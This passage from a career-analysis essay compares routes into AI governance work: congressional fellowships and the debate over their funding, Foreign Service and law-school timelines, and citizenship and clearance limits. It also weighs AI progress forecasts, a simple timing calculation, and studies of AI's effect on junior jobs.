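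The complaint about selection is stronger. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so this wasn't a test of belief. But, as with Tarbell, the wording could have affected who applied. If it did, Congress may hear less from specialists in discrimination or labour law, whose fields have no donor as large.

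Party bias is a less convincing charge. The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

The proposed remedies differ widely in severity. Stretton's rule would stop Horizon fellows from working on AI, since AI policy is one of the main interests of the foundation that funded them. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. Disclosure would take little effort. An office could name the original donor, as well as Horizon, wherever it lists its fellow, and colleagues could then decide how much weight to give the fellow's advice. Disclosure would not correct an imbalance in who applies. Other donors would have to fund other kinds of expert to do that.

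### Fellows supported by technology companies

Two months later, Bordelon reported on fellows with more direct links to industry. The AAAS had placed six AI specialists in Senate offices as a "rapid response" cohort. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, enough for roughly two of the six fellows, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows, each took one of the AAAS fellows.

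The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of the AAAS at a dinner in July 2023, pointing out that the next regular class wouldn't start until September 2024. He then asked friends, many of whom ran technology companies, to contribute. The fellows were in place by October 2023.

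The AAAS said that no company could influence who got a fellowship or where they worked, and several of the companies said they played no part in either decision. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative. These safeguards rebut the charge that OpenAI chose a senator's adviser, but someone with a position at two companies with a stake in the matter had still proposed the subject, the timing and the target. Stretton compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

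Other fellowships have advertised their sponsors. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows in House offices, one "presented by" Google and the other by Facebook. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thought this was probably legal and "almost certainly" unethical. But he saw fellowships such as TechCongress and the AAAS programme as a useful stopgap while committees lacked their own technical staff.

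A technology company has a clearer financial interest in AI law than Open Philanthropy does, so its money deserves at least as much suspicion. The offices gave similar defenses in both cases, saying that the senator makes the decisions and senior staff supervise the fellow. This does limit a fellow's power, but less so when nobody else in the office understands the clause under discussion.

### New programmes since 2025

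Horizon has since moved towards more experienced people. The 2027 cohort is the first with senior fellows, who may lead projects and advise top officials. In 2026 Horizon also opened an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people with government or policy experience who could join an executive branch office as soon as possible. These recruits need less training and can be useful sooner. But because they have already worked in policy, the programme can't take credit for bringing them into the field. It contributes by moving them to an office that needs them, and it would have to measure that differently.

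The Foundation for American Innovation instead trains mid-career staff who already work in Congress or the administration, through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It doesn't have to find them jobs or pay their salaries, and they don't take a position from anyone else. They also know how their offices work. A few sessions might be enough to teach a legislative aide how to read an evaluation, though not how to design one. The foundation also helps run a network for more senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. The organisers would need to bring in critics of those companies too, or the trips could become another form of lobbying.

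Fellowships compete with heavy lobbying. Transformer, whose publisher shares a major funder with Horizon, reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. Only part of that concerned AI. Good Ventures provided $11.8 million for Horizon in 2023, which is the same order of magnitude. But that money paid for people who work under a legislator's direction, and many of them never deal with a bill on AI.

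Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly supports outside fellowships but asks why Congress doesn't simply hire these people. He told Bordelon that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so offices never build lasting expertise. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office had one of the AAAS fellows, said that more money for permanent staff would reduce the need for fellowships.

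Congress has made some progress in adding technical staff. GAO's science and technology team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Graves estimates that a new Office of Technology Assessment would cost close to $100 million a year. Keeping fellows who want to stay would be much cheaper, because someone else has paid to recruit them and they have spent a year learning the job. According to Moore's 2023 figures, about a third of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but couldn't.

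## How long each route takes and whom it admits

An engineer who decided in December 2026 to work on AI governance might join a congressional office by spring or qualify as a lawyer at the end of 2030. Whether the law degree is worth the wait depends partly on how fast AI develops, since someone who qualifies in 2030 can't help with a law that Congress passes in 2028.

The times below run from application to the first day of work. The entries for Congress and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) are rough guesses.

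| Route | Time to a working post | Citizenship and clearance | Usual experience | Effect of the party in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional staff | Weeks to several months | Mostly US citizens, some green card holders; few posts need a clearance | Internships, campaigns, policy or technical work | Very strong |
| Horizon fellowship | 10 to 12 months | Right to work in the US, though agencies usually want citizens | Knowledge of a technology | Depends on the host |
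| US federal agency | About three months before 2025, longer with a clearance | Nearly always US citizens | Anything from a degree to a long career | Moderate for civil servants, decisive for political appointees |
| US Foreign Service | More than 18 months | US citizens with Top Secret clearance | None required | Moderate and growing |
| EU AI Office | Several months | EU citizens | Technical, legal or policy work | Weak |
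| AISI | Probably a few months | Open to foreigners, but vetting can require years of residence in Britain | Research, engineering or security | Weak so far |
| Law, including the degree | About four years | None for a US licence, but federal posts usually go to citizens | A bachelor's degree | Weak outside government |
| Tarbell fellowship | About nine months | Right to work in the US, UK or Hong Kong | Journalism or expertise in another subject | Weak |

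### From the deadline to the first day

Applications for the 2027 Horizon fellowship closed on 30 August 2026. According to Binghamton University, Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November and train the fellows from January to March, and most will start work in the summer. Fellows can keep their old jobs during the training, so they lose little income while they wait.

Missing the deadline makes the wait much longer. If Horizon keeps the same calendar, an engineer who decides in December 2026 will apply in August 2027 and start in summer 2028, about a year and a half after deciding. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is faster for people who have already worked in policy, but it is open only to US citizens, and Horizon prefers applicants with a security clearance, which Opportunity Desk says lets them start considerably sooner.

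The US Foreign Service held its entrance test every quarter in 2026, and registration opened a month before each test. According to the State Department, candidates who pass the test and the assessment then go through medical checks, a background investigation and a final review. Those who pass these join a register that ranks them by career track, and the department makes offers from it. The State Department's *How can I prepare for the Foreign Service Officer Test (FSOT)?* tells candidates to expect at least 18 months between the test and the register. That advice may predate the latest changes to the process, so the wait could now be different.

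Reaching the register doesn't guarantee a job. In September 2025 the department told everyone on the register to retake the test, and the diplomats' professional association, AFSA (2025), objected that these candidates had already met every requirement. The department changed the test again in April 2026 and replaced one of its review panels with a written exam, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department to reform and ‘modernize’ US Foreign Service Officer program*. Someone who takes the test in early 2027 probably won't reach the register before the second half of 2028, shortly before a new president takes office and perhaps changes the rules again.

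Experienced people may soon have another route into diplomacy through a State Department pilot programme for hiring diplomats in mid-career (Heckman, 2026, *State Department seeks mid-career hires to join its ranks after widespread layoffs*). But staff whom the department laid off in 2025 have had little success in the hiring process, so experience alone may not be enough.

A US law degree has the most predictable timeline. Someone who applies during the winter of 2026–27 can start in late summer 2027, graduate in May 2030, take the bar exam that July and receive a licence some months later. Law students usually spend their summers in legal jobs, so they can do some useful work before they qualify.

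### Citizenship, clearances and politics

People without US citizenship have few ways into the federal government. The competitive service, which covers many civilian posts, generally admits only citizens. Congress often extends the restriction to other posts through spending laws, according to the Secret Service. 80,000 Hours notes that green card holders can take some congressional jobs, though these are harder for them to get, and that many think tanks are open to non-citizens.

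Horizon is open to anyone who is eligible to work in the United States and can start full-time by August 2027, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A non-citizen fellow would probably have the best chance at a think tank. The Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that states can't require lawyers to be citizens, but a foreign lawyer without a green card still needs permission to work, according to Harvard Law School's *International Student Guide*. For many Europeans, the AI Office or AISI is a more realistic goal than Washington.

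Security clearances add a delay that applicants can't predict. DCSA, the agency that carries out most US background investigations, says in its *FAQs* that there is no set timeframe. 80,000 Hours warns that clearances can take many months and that current marijuana use generally disqualifies an applicant, even in states where it is legal.

Career posts used to offer some protection from politics, but that protection has weakened. Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* that in August 2026 the department was looking for more jobs to move into a category whose holders it can dismiss at will. New diplomats now attend lectures on "America First" foreign policy. WTOP News' *El Departamento de Estado anuncia “reformas” al examen del servicio exterior* (2026) reports that John Dinkelman, the head of AFSA, fears the department is replacing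 veterans with easily manipulated beginners. He represents the people who lost their jobs, so he has a stake in the dispute, but a technical adviser needs to be able to tell a minister, without risking dismissal, that a proposal won't work.

### Why forecasts of AI bear on the choice

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed career timing in a 2026 interview on its podcast. He cited a forecast of rapid progress by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research and development will be automated by the end of 2028, meaning that an AI system could build its successor without human involvement. Todd thinks AI companies could then run the equivalent of millions of researchers, and several years of progress might happen in one. Governments would have little time to write new rules, so people already in relevant jobs would matter most.

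In Todd's slowest scenario, current methods soon stop producing large gains, extra computing becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he describes as AI that can do almost any job people can do remotely, would take that long to arrive. Todd doesn't give this scenario a probability in the interview. He told Michaelson, another interviewer, that there was at least a one-in-three chance of "far more powerful AI" within two to five years. That estimate leaves plenty of room for slower progress, but "far more powerful" is too vague to check later.

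Clark and Todd are forecasting different things, which explains part of the gap between their dates. AI might automate its own research years before it could do nearly every office job. Clark also works for a company that sells AI, though Todd says he heard similar views at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Neither forecast shows when a person in governance would stop being useful. A regulator might have more to do after AI research is automated, as long as governments can still enforce their rules.

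### A calculation with invented probabilities

Suppose influence on AI governance matters only until a certain date. There is a 25% chance that the date is three years away, a 50% chance that it is nine years away, and a 25% chance that it is 24 years away. These figures are invented, but they roughly match Todd's fast, middle and slow scenarios.

A one-year route would give someone two, eight or 23 years in post before the date, with a probability-weighted average of 10.25 years (0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 23). A four-year route would get them there too late in the fast scenario and give them five or 20 years in the others, an average of 7.5. The slower route is therefore better only if it makes the person at least 1.4 times as influential in each year of work.

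If the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the averages fall to 5.9 and 3.5 years, and the slower route must make the person about 1.7 times as influential. Even a large shift towards the fast scenario raises this requirement by only about a quarter. But the chance that the four-year route produces nothing rises from 25% to 60%, which may matter more to someone who would hate to have wasted the training.

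The model leaves out influence during training. If each year of training were worth a quarter as much as a year in the job, the factor in the original example would fall from 1.4 to about 1.2. The model also treats every year before the date as equally valuable. If a year in the fast scenario were worth three times as much, because fewer people would be ready to help, the factor would rise to 1.5 with the original probabilities and 2.4 with the faster ones.

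People can also change careers later. A congressional aide can go to law school after three years if AI develops slowly, but a law student can't get back the years spent in school if it develops quickly. The student could leave early, but would still have tuition to pay. The model also leaves out rejection. Many fellowship applicants are rejected, so a one-year route with a 10% chance of success could easily take longer than a degree.

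### Advice for and against long training

Todd's advice depends on age. He thinks students should usually plan for somewhat slower AI progress, because after ten years of working their way up in government, someone might be able to do 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. People who are already established have less to gain from more preparation and can concentrate on the fast scenario. He advises most people not to assume that only the next three years matter.

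Todd's factor of 10 is for an experienced official compared with a new graduate, so it doesn't measure how much law school adds to a person's influence. Long training that multiplied influence by 10 would easily pass the model's test. But by the time a lawyer starts work, someone who skipped law school already has three years' experience. The degree has to add more influence than those three years do, which is much harder to show.

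An advanced degree is worth more for some jobs, such as arguing cases in court. 80,000 Hours says that senior government roles often require or strongly prefer a policy master's, a law degree or a relevant doctorate. Such a degree can also let someone enter an agency at a higher grade.

Lawsen (2023), then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, defended long training in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*. He used estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus, which then implied a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and a 9% chance that it already existed by the site's definition. On those figures, a career that started six years later would keep 41/91, or 45%, of its value, so a doctorate would have to slightly more than double a person's impact to make up for the delay. Lawsen thought a person's fit for a doctorate could easily make a bigger difference than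 that. He also pointed out that doctoral students produce research, and that leaving a programme is easier than getting into one.

One reply to Lawsen was that he had underestimated the urgency, because the AI safety field was growing by perhaps 40% a year and one more person made a bigger difference early on. Some work also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people can't do in one year what ten people could do in ten years. Lawsen answered that work done shortly before AGI can be better targeted, because people will know more about what AGI looks like, and that experienced leaders become more valuable as beginners join.

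Both arguments apply to governance. Someone who drafts a law early may set the wording that other states copy, as New York copied California's, while someone who drafts one later will know which incidents happened. A six-year doctorate started when Lawsen wrote would end around January 2029, just after Clark's date.

Todd says people can sometimes move into policy or communications work on AI within a few months. He suggests a short course, conversations with people in the field, many applications and a piece of work to show employers. He admits that many of the jobs are very competitive, and advises people who get no offers to spend a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere. His organisation helps people make such moves and probably hears more from those who succeed, so "a few months" is better treated as a good outcome than a typical one.

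It makes sense for an engineer who can already read a test report to apply for the faster routes first and consider a long degree only for a job that requires one. A student with no particular expertise has more reason to get further training, especially if it includes work on AI.

### Whether junior posts will still exist

Junior staff in these professions spend much of their time summarising documents and writing first drafts, which AI now does well. Todd expects many organisations to have more managers and fewer junior staff. But he thinks people overestimate job losses in the near term, because automating part of a job can make the worker more valuable. For example, AI can read medical scans, yet radiologist employment has risen, since reading scans takes only about a third of radiologists' time.

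The evidence for law and journalism is mixed. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) studied 11 occupations in Denmark, including journalists and legal professionals. It found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Its data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work on their own.

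Freelance writers seem to have suffered sooner than staff reporters. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that freelancers on Upwork in the most affected occupations got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less after ChatGPT appeared. A client can stop hiring a freelancer immediately, whereas a newspaper has to lay off a reporter or leave a vacancy unfilled. The decline in freelance work may therefore be an early sign of what will happen to staff jobs, or freelance work may be easier to replace.

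Young employees also look more vulnerable than older ones. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held up. The clearest examples were software developers and customer service staff, so the finding can't be applied directly to legislative aides or junior lawyers.

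Legislative offices may be slower to cut junior posts than companies. A senator who saves staff time can't keep the money as profit and will probably ask the same people to follow more bills. Donors pay for many of the fellowships, so those posts depend more on the donors' priorities than on what it costs to produce a first draft. Newsrooms have a stronger reason to cut junior posts, since many are short of money.

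Todd warns that current employment figures could be a poor guide, because an AI system that can do 4% of a job one year might do 32% the next. This is a particular problem for law students, because someone who starts in 2027 has to guess what firms and agencies will want from a new lawyer in 2030. Someone who takes a one-year fellowship can look at the market again when it ends.
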